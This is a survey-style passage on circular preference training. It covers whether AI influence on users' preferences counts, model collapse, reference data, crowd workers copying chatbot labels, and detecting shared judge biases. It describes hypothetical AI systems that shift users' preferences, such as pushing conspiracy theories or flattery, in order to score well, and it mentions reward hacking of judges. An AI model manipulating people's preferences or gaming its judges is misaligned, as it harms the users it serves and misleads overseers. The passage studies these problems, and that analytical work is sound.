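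Wei and colleagues also trained an image model on pictures picked by simulated users. When the users initially liked only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats became dominant when the users initially liked cats. But the users' tastes moved only a hundredth of the way in each round, and a fixed taste for airplanes would have had much the same effect. The experiment confirms that initial tastes determine which images dominate, but it barely tests what changing tastes add.

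### Which preferences count after influence?

In the last row of the table, people who originally preferred style B now sincerely prefer style A. They would say they were satisfied in a survey, and new preference labels would show that the model is giving them what they want. Whether this is a problem depends on whether their original preference should still matter.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight answers to this question. In one of its examples, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob a conspiracy theory. At first, Bob rates being shown one at −100 and being left alone at 10. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates being shown another at 100 and being left alone at −100.

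If the AI judges each step by what Bob wants at that moment, three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores only 30, so the AI should convert him. Judging every step by what Bob wants at the end is even more permissive, because it ignores his original objection. Carroll and colleagues think standard preference training can resemble this second approach, since annotators judge an answer after it may have already persuaded or flattered them.

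Relying on Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the developer first asked, the AI would keep showing them to him, and would try to convince him again if he changed his mind. Collecting new feedback from time to time might not help, because Bob would ask for more of the same if he still believed them.

Serving a person's initial wants doesn't always prevent unwelcome influence either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there after he stopped wanting it.

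Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. After exercising, she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would side with Diana's later preference but Bob's earlier one. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the ratings can give both answers.

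A more cautious rule allows the AI to influence a person only if the person would rate its behavior at least as highly as inaction, both with their original wants and with any others they could come to have. This protects Bob, but it also forbids nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many situations the rule would leave the AI unable to do anything.

Three everyday cases show what these rules miss. Imagine someone who dislikes jazz, but whose music assistant keeps playing it and explaining what to listen for until she loves it. A rule based on her initial wants would forbid this, and so would the cautious rule if she had said only that she disliked jazz. A rule based on her later wants would allow it. Most people would probably agree with her later view, especially if she had been curious about jazz and could have turned it off at any time. She may have already wanted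 to broaden her taste, which her ratings of individual songs would not show.

A writer might ask an assistant for honest criticism, get constant praise, and eventually want nothing else. The flattery is acceptable by her later preferences, but her initial preferences and the cautious rule correctly exclude it. If she had enjoyed flattery from the start, however, it would be acceptable by all of these standards. An objection would then need another basis, such as whether she would still value the praise if she knew that the assistant praised everything.

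In the third case, a man with a cold wants an assistant to recommend antibiotics, until it explains that they don't work against viruses. He now prefers a different answer, but he still wants to get well. Carroll and colleagues argue that a change in belief like this should generally not count as a change in what someone wants, and suggest that an AI could judge outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct. The man's later preference is better because it rests on a true belief. If the assistant had talked him into a false belief, his earlier preference would be the better guide.

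Neither the earlier nor the later preference should therefore be the standard just because of when the person held it. A more promising test is whether the person would accept the change after learning how it came about. The jazz lover and the man with the cold probably would, but the writer might not. However, someone must decide what counts as being well informed, and a developer who decides this may substitute its own values for the user's. The test also requires knowing whether a fact, a habit or a compliment changed the man's mind, while a preference label records only which answer he chose.

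Another option is to ask what people would have wanted if the AI had never influenced them. Comparing people who had used a model with similar people who had not could help a developer detect its influence. But treating the non-users' preferences as the standard would reject harmless or useful changes, such as a new love of jazz or a corrected belief, along with a taste for flattery.

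## Why keep human data, and how much

Whichever preferences a developer decides to respect, it needs some way to keep training tied to them. The usual proposal is a human anchor: human-made data or human decisions, independent of the models, that hold the loop to human values. The argument for an anchor has three premises:

1. The target of training is what people value.
2. A closed loop adds no information about that target.
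3. Errors in the loop need not cancel.

The conclusion is that independent human input must continue.

The first premise applies better to a condolence letter than to a proof. People value correct proofs, but software can check whether a proof is correct without consulting them. The argument therefore applies mainly to judgments that no outside check can settle.

The second premise follows from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let V stand for people's values, M₀ for the models at the start of the loop, including the judge, and Mₜ for the models after t generations. If nothing else comes in, then

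I(V; Mₜ) ≤ I(V; M₀)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. No amount of judging and retraining can raise this above its starting value.

One reply is that the starting value is very high, because the model was pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing. The inequality also limits only what information the models hold, not how well they use it. For example, the grading of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model moved slightly closer to people's without new human labels.

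This reply is a good reason to think that a little human input can achieve a lot, but it doesn't make human input unnecessary. Pre-training text records the values of nurses, propagandists and trolls, and a model can't learn from the text alone whose values its developer wants it to serve. Llama and Gemma models both learned from huge collections of text, yet the reward models built on them differ in whether they rate freedom or love as the greater thing. The text also stops at a certain date, so it can't show what people think of things invented since.

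The third premise is modest and well supported. A judge's steady preference for lists does not cancel out as random errors tend to. Most of the traits that Roe and colleagues followed over many generations persisted or faded instead of growing, so runaway error is not the normal outcome. But a bias that persists in the judge, even without growing, is enough to change a model under repeated selection.

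The conclusion is slightly too strong. Human data collected years ago are still independent of the loop if the developer keeps and reuses them, so the premises require human data to stay in training, not necessarily that people keep producing more. The reason to collect fresh data is that old data stop covering the tasks and values that matter. Labels from 2023 on short chat answers are little help in judging an agent's week of software work, and they can't reflect later changes in people's values.

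### What the model-collapse experiments established

Model collapse is the best-known evidence for keeping human data, but the famous results depend on discarding that data. In the early experiments, including much of the work by Shumailov and colleagues, each model trained only on the previous model's output. Suppose each generation estimates an average from a sample, with a typical sampling error of 1, and the next generation samples from that estimate. Each generation adds an independent error, so the typical error after t generations is √t, or 10 after 100 generations.

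Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that nobody deletes the internet after training a model. If each generation's output instead joins everything collected before, the newest batch is only one of t equal batches, and its error counts for 1/t. The variance of the estimate is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The typical error stays below 1.3 however long the process runs, even though the human share of the data shrinks toward zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that accumulating data kept the error bounded in experiments too.

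Part of the remaining dispute was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one experiment with an image generator, the measured error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had become worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped growing.

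Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic decline if developers keep accumulating data, but they do expect models to lose some rare material. In a simple model of the process, the number of generations before only one output remains is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its entropy, a measure of variety. With web-scale data, this would take trillions of generations. Uncommon views and dialects would start to disappear much sooner, though nobody knows how quickly.

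Later work has not settled the definition of collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes judging it by what is likely in a single chain of models, since a developer can't afford to run many chains and average the results. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. That would be a serious loss, but it is different from getting worse with each generation.

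*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. In its framework, a model collapses if any chain of training data leads from an unstable source to that model. A model that learns only from synthetic data can avoid collapse if every source behind that data is stable. The share of machine-written text is therefore a poor measure of the risk of collapse in circular training.

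These results mostly concern random error, but a biased judge pushes in the same direction every time. In the earlier example, people are indifferent between two writing styles, but a judge choosing between two candidates prefers style A 55% of the time. If each generation trains only on the latest selections, A's share passes 99.9% within 100 generations. If equal batches accumulate on top of an evenly split human batch, the push toward A at generation t shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, and A reaches only about 60% in the same time. Accumulation greatly slows the drift toward A but never stops it. The drift slows much less if synthetic data grow so fast that the newest batch always makes up half the total, because the push then stays at half the strength it would have without accumulation.

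Accumulating data is also less natural in post-training than in pre-training. Lambert notes that developers particularly want labels on answers from their current models. This gives them a reason to discard old labels.

### How much reference data would hold a bias in check

Reference data are data from outside the loop that the developer mixes into training at every generation. Unlike an accumulating archive, they keep a constant share. Let ρ be that share, and suppose the reference data are half style A and half style B. If s is A's current share of the model's output, the same 55:45 judge with two candidates gives

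new share of A = ρ × 0.5 + (1 − ρ) × (s + 0.1 × s × (1 − s))

The second part is the selection rule from before, and the first pulls the model back toward an even split. A's share stops changing when the two balance, which happens when

s = 0.5 + ((1 − ρ)/ρ) × 0.1 × s × (1 − s)

The table starts from a model that uses both styles equally.

| Share of reference data | Style A after 10 generations | Style A in the long run |
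|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| 1% | 72% | 95% |
| 10% | 64% | 69% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 52.5% |

Even 1% reference data prevents A from taking over completely, though it makes almost no difference in the first ten generations. Using half reference data limits the bias to 2.5 percentage points. Any share below 100% leaves some bias, because the judge remains just as biased and the reference data only dilute its effect. A stronger bias requires more reference data to contain. If the judge preferred A 73% of the time, A would settle at 61% with half reference data.

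The starting model no longer affects the outcome, so a model that began by writing 90% of its answers in style B would end up at the same figures. The reference data do affect it, and any bias in them passes into the model. If 60% of the reference data were in style A and they made up half the training data, the model would end up writing 62% of its answers in style A with the 55:45 judge. If people preferred A 55% of the time, the same reference data would keep style B available to the large minority who like it.

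Ferbach and colleagues prove more general limits for a loop that starts from the reference data and keeps mixing them in. The average of exp(r), their measure of reward, stays above its level in the reference data, so selection still improves the model by the judge's standard. The model also stays close to the reference data if λ, the ratio of synthetic to reference data, is below 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of candidates. The distance, measured as a KL divergence, is then at most

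−log(1 − λ × (K − 1))

The limit exists because choosing one of K candidates can make an output at most K times as common, so choosing between two can at most double its share. If less than half of the training data are synthetic, mixing in reference data reduces the selected portion by more than half, which keeps repeated doubling from compounding without limit. For example, with two-thirds reference data, no output ever becomes more than twice as common as it is in the reference data.

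The guarantee requires more than half of the data to be reference data with two candidates, and more than three-quarters with four, as in Midjourney. These figures are high because the proof allows for any judge, however extreme. Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images in an experiment that rewarded images for a classifier's confidence. The shares of the ten classes stayed roughly equal, whereas they had drifted apart without real images. The average reward still rose before leveling off.

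In the theorem by Wei and colleagues, users' tastes can move along with the model. They show that, with enough reference data, each update brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion. All starting points must then lead to the same outcome. The synthetic share has to be smaller than

1 / (L₁ + 2 × L₂)

where L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)), L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ), and τ is how consistently users choose the output with the higher reward. When τ is close to zero, this allows almost one-sixth synthetic data, so the guarantee always needs more than 83% reference data. When τ is 1, it needs 99.7%.

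Wei and colleagues set τ to 5 in their main experiments. At that value, the formula permits about one synthetic example in ten billion. They used only 90% reference data, and the image classes still stayed nearly balanced for 20 rounds, whether users initially liked airplanes or cats. This suggests that training can stay stable with far less reference data than the theorem requires. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

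The composition of the reference data can matter as much as the amount. In another experiment, users initially liked airplanes, and the goal was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each. When an even mix of reference images made up half of the training data, all four classes fell short, at 5.9–7.7%. Raising the share to 80% met the goal. A mix weighted toward the four classes also met it, with a share of only 33% and at about two-thirds of the cost under the prices the researchers assumed. These are single runs, and the cheaper mix worked because the researchers knew which classes to protect, while a developer who hasn't noticed that a habit is disappearing can't add extra examples of it.

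### Sending selected comparisons to people

Reference data dilute a judge's bias, while human labels can correct the judge itself. Because human labeling is expensive, many researchers have tried to have people label only the comparisons that a model is likely to get wrong.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, report that this can match full human labeling with 6–7% of the human work. They tested the method on two datasets, HH-RLHF and TL;DR, a collection of summaries. It works in steps:

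1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the scores support the labels. Strong support suggests an easy, correct label, and weak or negative support suggests a hard pair or a mistake.
4. It reverses the labels that the scores contradict most strongly and sends people the next most doubtful group.
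5. A new reward model trains on the human labels and the apparently safe model labels, and the process repeats.

Students trained with DPO on the resulting labels even outperformed students trained on the full human-labeled data.

The method is well suited to catching inconsistent mistakes but could miss consistent ones. Suppose the judge almost always prefers a list. The reward model learns this preference, so its scores agree with the labels, the pairs look easy, and nobody reviews them. If the judge occasionally picks a better answer without a list, that correct label looks like a mistake, and step 4 may reverse it. Xu and colleagues do ask people to check a sample of the easiest labels, less than 0.1% of the data, and found no serious disagreement in their own experiments. This check may be the most important part of the procedure for a developer worried about a shared or inherited bias.

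The wider evidence on how to choose comparisons is mixed. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors near-ties, because a person's judgment is most informative when the reward model can't predict it. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling in repeated rounds of DPO with small modern models. That study tested only one selection strategy and leaves open what happens with models above 70 billion parameters.

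Random sampling also keeps the judge's blind spots from influencing what people see, and it can require few human comparisons. Suppose a developer has pairs of answers that differ only in style and wants to tell whether people are indifferent or share a judge's 55% preference for one style. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection), about 800 human comparisons would be enough. A 60% preference would take about 200, but a 51% preference would take about 20,000. Such a test can detect only a bias that someone has thought to test for.

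Small human samples can also make model judgments more useful. *DIAL* (2026) combines up to 21 model judges with human comparisons to rank models, using as few as 60 human comparisons in one test. That few human comparisons often couldn't produce a usable ranking on their own. When model judgments were also scarce, the version that let human comparisons revise the judges' consensus performed better than the version that kept to that consensus.

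*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tested labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In a small human evaluation, a student model trained on the probe's labels with IPO, a relative of DPO, beat one trained on all 50,000 original labels 76.2% of the time. With DPO, the student trained on the original labels did better. How many human labels a project can do without therefore depends on the training method as well as the quality of the replacement labels.

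The percentage of human data needed varies among these uses. A few hundred comparisons may expose a large formatting bias, while Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to remove most of the difference in values between two reward models. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) gives a method for calculating how many human ratings a study needs alongside model ratings. According to the paper, model ratings can replace human ratings where the question is well defined and errors have minor consequences, but expert ratings are the standard for safety and mental health.

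### What developers disclose

Public figures on actual practice are scarce. Ai2 has been more open than most developers, and its account of Olmo 3 shows that at least 250,000 preference pairs were not judged by humans.

According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, experts annotated some of the math and science questions, staff wrote grading criteria, and people composed the first prompts for safety training. The report doesn't give the share of preference data that came from people. Even a precise percentage would be hard to interpret, because one sentence in a rubric can affect millions of model judgments, while one preference label affects very little.

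### Anchors other than human labels

An anchor must be independent of the loop's mistakes, but it doesn't have to consist of ongoing human judgments. In the language experiment by Guo and colleagues, selection by a larger, frozen model reduced the loss of irregular English verb forms from 43% to 15%. The selecting model had learned from human text, so its independence came from being frozen and outside the loop. It would not have helped with a fault it shared with the models it was selecting from.

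Kimi K2 combines several anchors. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned to judge answers from public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to an open-ended request, then compares them in pairs as its own critic. It applies general rubrics, rules against known tricks such as opening with praise for the question, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of request. The critic may weigh many of these rubrics against its own learned preferences, so its judgment can still drift.

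To limit this, Moonshot keeps updating the critic with answers to tasks that have verifiable rewards, such as math problems and code with tests. Some of the tests were written by humans and come from the pre-training data. Moonshot also mixes hand-picked, high-quality examples into reinforcement learning so that the model doesn't forget them. These examples work much like reference data, and they matter because K2's training penalizes distance from the previous version of the model, so many small steps can still lead far from the original.

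Moonshot says that updating the critic on checkable tasks grounds its more subjective judgments. This is plausible for some of the skills involved. A critic that learns to spot contradictions in proofs may also spot them in essays, and practice at checking code against a specification could help it detect when a poem is missing half of what was requested. Bad advice often contains factual or logical mistakes, so a better checker should catch more of it.

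But passing a unit test doesn't show how blunt a friend should be or whether a eulogy should mention an old quarrel. Two critics could agree on every math problem and disagree completely about both questions. Training on checkable tasks doesn't favor either critic, so it can't correct a bad preference that doesn't affect the answers to those tasks. It might even strengthen one, because direct, confident answers usually work well in arithmetic but often work badly in conversations about grief or politics.

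K2's rubrics penalize disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and they favor a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot warns that the critic may therefore reward confident answers to ambiguous questions, and that the model may sometimes overstate its certainty. People chose those rules, so the bias probably comes from a human-made anchor, and it is not obvious how the verifiable rewards would remove it.

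K2 did well on subjective tasks. It won 85% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a model, and in July 2025 it was the highest-ranked open model on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 user votes. But neither result isolates the effect of updating the critic, because K2 also had a strong base model, human-written rubrics and a great deal of other training. A direct test would train two copies of the critic, update only one on checkable tasks, and compare both with new human judgments of letters, advice and stories. If the updated copy agreed with people more often than the other copy only when one answer contained a mistake, the updates would have improved its ability to find mistakes in such writing but not its taste.

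## Whether human labels still come from humans

Human labels can correct circular training only if people reach their judgments independently of the models being corrected. Paying a person for a label doesn't guarantee this. A worker hired to compare two answers may paste both into ChatGPT and click the one it recommends. The dataset then records ChatGPT's choice as a human label.

A label is human in the sense that matters here to the extent that the person formed the judgment independently of those models. There are roughly four grades, from least to most independent:

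1. The worker submits a chatbot's answer as her own.
2. She sees a model's suggested label before she chooses.
3. She asks a model for help with facts or checks, but makes the choice herself.
4. She judges without help, although she may use AI every day.

A label of any grade can be correct, but less independent labels are worse at exposing a model's mistakes. In the earlier example, about 800 human comparisons were enough to tell whether people are indifferent between two styles or share a judge's 55% preference for one. If workers secretly copy 30% of the labels from that judge, indifferent people will seem to prefer its style 51.5% of the time. The gap to detect shrinks from 5 points to 3.5, so the developer needs about 1,600 comparisons. If they copy 80%, the developer needs about 20,000. Even then, the test works only if the developer knows how many labels workers copied.

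### How often crowd workers use chatbots

Most of the evidence concerns crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The best-known early estimate, from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is that 33–46% of workers on a Mechanical Turk summarizing task used a language model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell human summaries from machine ones and checked its results against workers' keystrokes. Soon afterward, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of workers on Prolific also used one.

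More recent figures vary widely. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open-ended question, or who admitted using AI. These criteria flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific sample was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, about 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may not have been separate people.

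Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed model-written answers in their data. This 44% is a share of researchers, not of answers. It could be too low, because some researchers may have missed the problem, or too high, because those who worried about it were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

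### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation comes from the method of detection. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, asked four OpenAI models to identify AI-written answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys dated from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so nearly every answer flagged in those was a false alarm. The false-alarm rate allows a rough correction:

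share of AI answers = (flagged after − flagged before) / (1 − flagged before)

| Detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–2024 surveys | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6% | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 39% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 56% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 54% | 20% |

The corrected figures are much closer together than the raw ones. They assume that the false-alarm rate stayed the same and that the detector caught every AI answer. If it missed some, the true share is higher. A stricter method, which looked for answers nearly identical to ones the researchers had generated in advance, flagged only 2–3% of the later answers.

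Asking people directly whether they used AI gives no more consistent results. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, 34% of participants from a popular online platform said they had used language models for open-ended questions. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted using them. In an experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, 31 workers left near-certain signs of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it.

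Researchers also measure different things. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis in which chatbots appeared to have completed 16% of the Mechanical Turk data. That figure measures full automation, so it can't be compared with the share of people who got help with an answer.

None of these studies measured AI use in preference labeling. A preference label takes one click, so a chatbot saves the worker no typing, but it does save reading two long answers. One result suggests that the figures for text may not apply to labeling. Participants whom Xu and Malkin flagged got an easy multiple-choice question right only 67% of the time, compared with 91% for everyone else, although current chatbots answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people pasted in text for the open questions and clicked through the rest carelessly. If preference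 labelers behave the same way, their labels may include more random clicks and fewer choices copied from a chatbot than the text studies suggest.

### Keeping chatbots out of the task

Recording when workers type and paste works fairly well for detecting chatbot use in written answers. It works less well for preference labels, because a worker can give a chatbot a screenshot and click on its choice without pasting anything.

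Asking workers not to use AI is easy and may help. When Xu and Malkin asked this on Prolific, the share of workers they flagged for using AI fell from 8% to zero, though with 50 people per group this could be chance. Asking for human answers also stopped some browser agents, AI systems that can fill in a survey by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude's and Gemini's agents always refused a survey that included such a request, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts.

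Veselovsky and colleagues tested ways to reduce AI use among 720 workers. Directly asking workers not to use AI, combined with showing the text as an image they couldn't copy, cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. But the request also made the human-written summaries slightly worse, since they kept fewer of the important terms. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting. At least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

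Closer supervision is harder to evade. One researcher told Velutharambath and colleagues that a small in-house group with regular spot checks was preferable to crowd workers. Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort, or the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. These measures cost more and may narrow the range of people who take part, a drawback if the aim is to learn what people in general value.

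A developer can also use labels collected before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when few workers had access to a capable chatbot. These labels provide a clean baseline, but they provide little information about newer tasks. They are also becoming a worse baseline for detecting AI text, because people are picking up chatbot vocabulary and a classifier trained on older human writing may mistake their writing for AI text.

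### Peer prediction

A preference label contains no prose to analyze, so any sign of copying has to come from the pattern of choices. Peer prediction is a way of scoring workers against one another when nobody knows the right answers. Simple agreement won't work, because workers who copy the same chatbot agree almost perfectly. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead ask whether workers agree more than a shared model would explain. Their method has four steps:

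1. A model labels the same comparisons as the workers, and the developer groups the comparisons by the model's choice.
2. Within each group, the developer calculates how often a worker agrees with a random peer on the same comparison.
3. The developer subtracts how often her answer to one comparison matches the peer's answer to a different one in the group.
4. The worker's score is the average over the groups, weighted by their size.

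In comparisons where the model chose the first answer, two workers who copy the model always choose the first answer too. They agree 100% of the time on both the same comparison and different ones, and since the score is the difference between those two rates, both score zero. If the first answer is really better in 70% of these comparisons, and honest workers independently pick the better answer 80% of the time, two honest workers agree 68% of the time on the same comparison but only 53% of the time on different ones, for a score of 0.15. A copier paired with an honest worker still scores zero, because always choosing the first answer matches the honest worker equally often in both cases.

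In practice, copied labels can vary, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had labeled. They replaced up to a fifth of the labelers with simulated cheaters who submitted GPT-4's choices, and others with cheaters who answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. A real labeler outscored a cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65–70% for four other methods and 50% for guessing. Some real labelers still scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had harder comparisons or were cheating themselves.

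The method depends on guessing which model the workers used. When the developer's labels came from a different model, the copied labels often still had a clear statistical link to human ones. The method also has no general guarantee against workers who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. It measures what a worker adds to the model's answer, not whether she was honest, so someone who independently agreed with the model every time would score zero, even though her agreement would be good evidence that the model was right.

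### Labels made with a suggestion on screen

Some projects show annotators a model's label on purpose and ask them to check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 410 crowd workers to test how this affects the labels. In the main part, groups of five workers tagged each of 200 quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about Covid vaccines and community support with themes such as mistrust or family influence. Some worked unaided, and others first saw GPT-4's suggested tags.

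Without suggestions, a majority of the workers applied 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, the figure was 81–87%, and telling workers that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's tags in advance, all five workers applied 38% of them, up from 8%. The suggestions made workers more confident but didn't save time. They also changed what the data seemed to show. Unaided workers found the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data in 4 quotes, while workers who saw suggestions found it in 19.

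Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Their measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Its tags were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the change in the human labels. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. Taking suggestions from one model and grading another might not solve the problem, because GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (0.62) more than either did with unaided people.

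Experts can also be influenced by a model's suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) reports that expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions.

Some of this shift may be improvement. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model identified clues that human annotators had missed, such as a complaint that a dish didn't look vegetarian, which suggested that the speaker was vegetarian. The themes in the vaccine conversations were open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show which labels were better. Even if the assisted labels are better, they can't be used to grade the model that suggested them independently of its own influence.

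It is easier to see when people miss errors if the task has definite answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct the ones they rejected. People skeptical of AI caught more errors, and bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Beck and colleagues also warn against using agreement between annotators as a sign of quality, since annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because of it.

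The simplest remedy is the one in *WhoSaidIt*, where annotators see the model's answer only after giving their own. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes showing people conflicting outputs from two models, so that they have to choose between them instead of accepting a single answer. This can't help when both models make the same mistake, because their outputs don't conflict.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes a weaker safeguard in a system for evaluating AI applications. Reviewers see a model judge's proposed label but have to select one themselves instead of clicking "approve". The system then uses their labels as the reference for deciding which model judges are reliable enough to use. But workers in the vaccine experiment who saw GPT-4's suggestions only as text also had to select every tag themselves, and they still adopted most of the suggestions. A judge could therefore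 seem reliable partly because reviewers had seen its suggestions, or those of a similar judge.

### Help from a model, and no help at all

The third grade, in which people consult a model but decide for themselves, is already part of a major preference dataset. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 26 million preference pairs, most of which models labeled or filtered. The developers used a much smaller "gold" set from human annotators to test the reward model and to give the model judges examples to follow. These annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, but the rules did not let them rely entirely on a model. The developers still call the result "human annotation".

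How independent these labels are depends on how the annotator uses a model. If she has it run code, the result depends mostly on the code. But if she asks it which of two essays is more moving, its preferences may enter the gold set and spread to millions of other labels. A developer could track this by recording what each annotator asked, since marking labels only as human or machine omits that information.

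Unaided judgments by people who use AI every day are the hardest to grade for human origin. Models may have partly shaped these people's standards, as with the annotator described earlier who reads model text all day, and keystroke records can't show how much.

An independent label can still be a poor record of what someone values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often have no settled view and make one up on the spot. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators didn't notice when researchers secretly swapped their stated preferences. People who don't notice a change to their own choice may be even less likely to notice a mistake in a label that a model filled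 in for them.

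## Detecting drift without an independent reference

Human labels are expensive, and a developer can't always be sure that a person made them. Checking for drift would be far easier using only what the training loop already produces, such as verdicts, scores and answers, and this does reveal some faults. But it can't distinguish a fault that all the judges share from something people value, even if the developer collects more of the judges' verdicts.

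### What agreement between judges can show

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, state the problem exactly. Leaving aside any constant difference between judges, each judge gives an answer

score = value + shared error + the judge's own error

Any quantity that varies from answer to answer can be added to the value and subtracted from the shared error without changing any score. For example, if every judge scores answers with a bulleted list 0.4 higher, people may like lists that much, or they may not care about lists and every judge may overrate them by 0.4. The scores would be identical in both cases, and so would their averages, correlations and disagreements. Choosing between the two explanations takes either outside information or an extra assumption, such as peer prediction's assumption that honest workers agree in ways a chatbot's answers don't explain.

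Comparisons have the same problem. To correct for a judge's bias toward elaborate answers, researchers often add a term for elaboration to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimate its size. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the comparisons contain no information about this term. If every elaborate answer is a little better than assumed and the judge's bias is smaller by the same amount, the predicted verdicts don't change. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, every possible size of bias fit the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons didn't help. The calculation still produces an estimate, but it depends on a built-in assumption that elaborate answers are no better, on average, than plain ones.

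In a group of ten related judges, any two might agree on 90% of comparisons because each judge is right about 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently. The majority verdict is then almost always right. But they might also agree that often because all ten tend to pick the more confident answer, which is the worse one in 30% of comparisons. If each judge independently departs from that tendency about 5% of the time, any two still agree on 90% of comparisons, but each judge is right in only 68% and the majority in 70%. Nobody could tell from the verdicts alone which explanation is correct. The second is realistic, because good models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

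The 10% of cases in which two judges disagree are more informative than the 90% in which they agree. If one answer really is better in each disagreement, at least one judge must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Their agreement puts no useful upper limit on that rate.

### Checks from inside the loop

Some tests check whether a judge's verdicts are consistent. Swapping the order of two answers exposes a judge that picks answers by their position. Because only the order changes, Xu and colleagues could estimate this bias from the verdicts alone. By their estimates, a small Qwen judge would pick the first of two equal answers 75% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would pick the second 79% of the time. Other tests check for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge that always picks the longer answer passes all of these tests because its verdicts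 are consistent.

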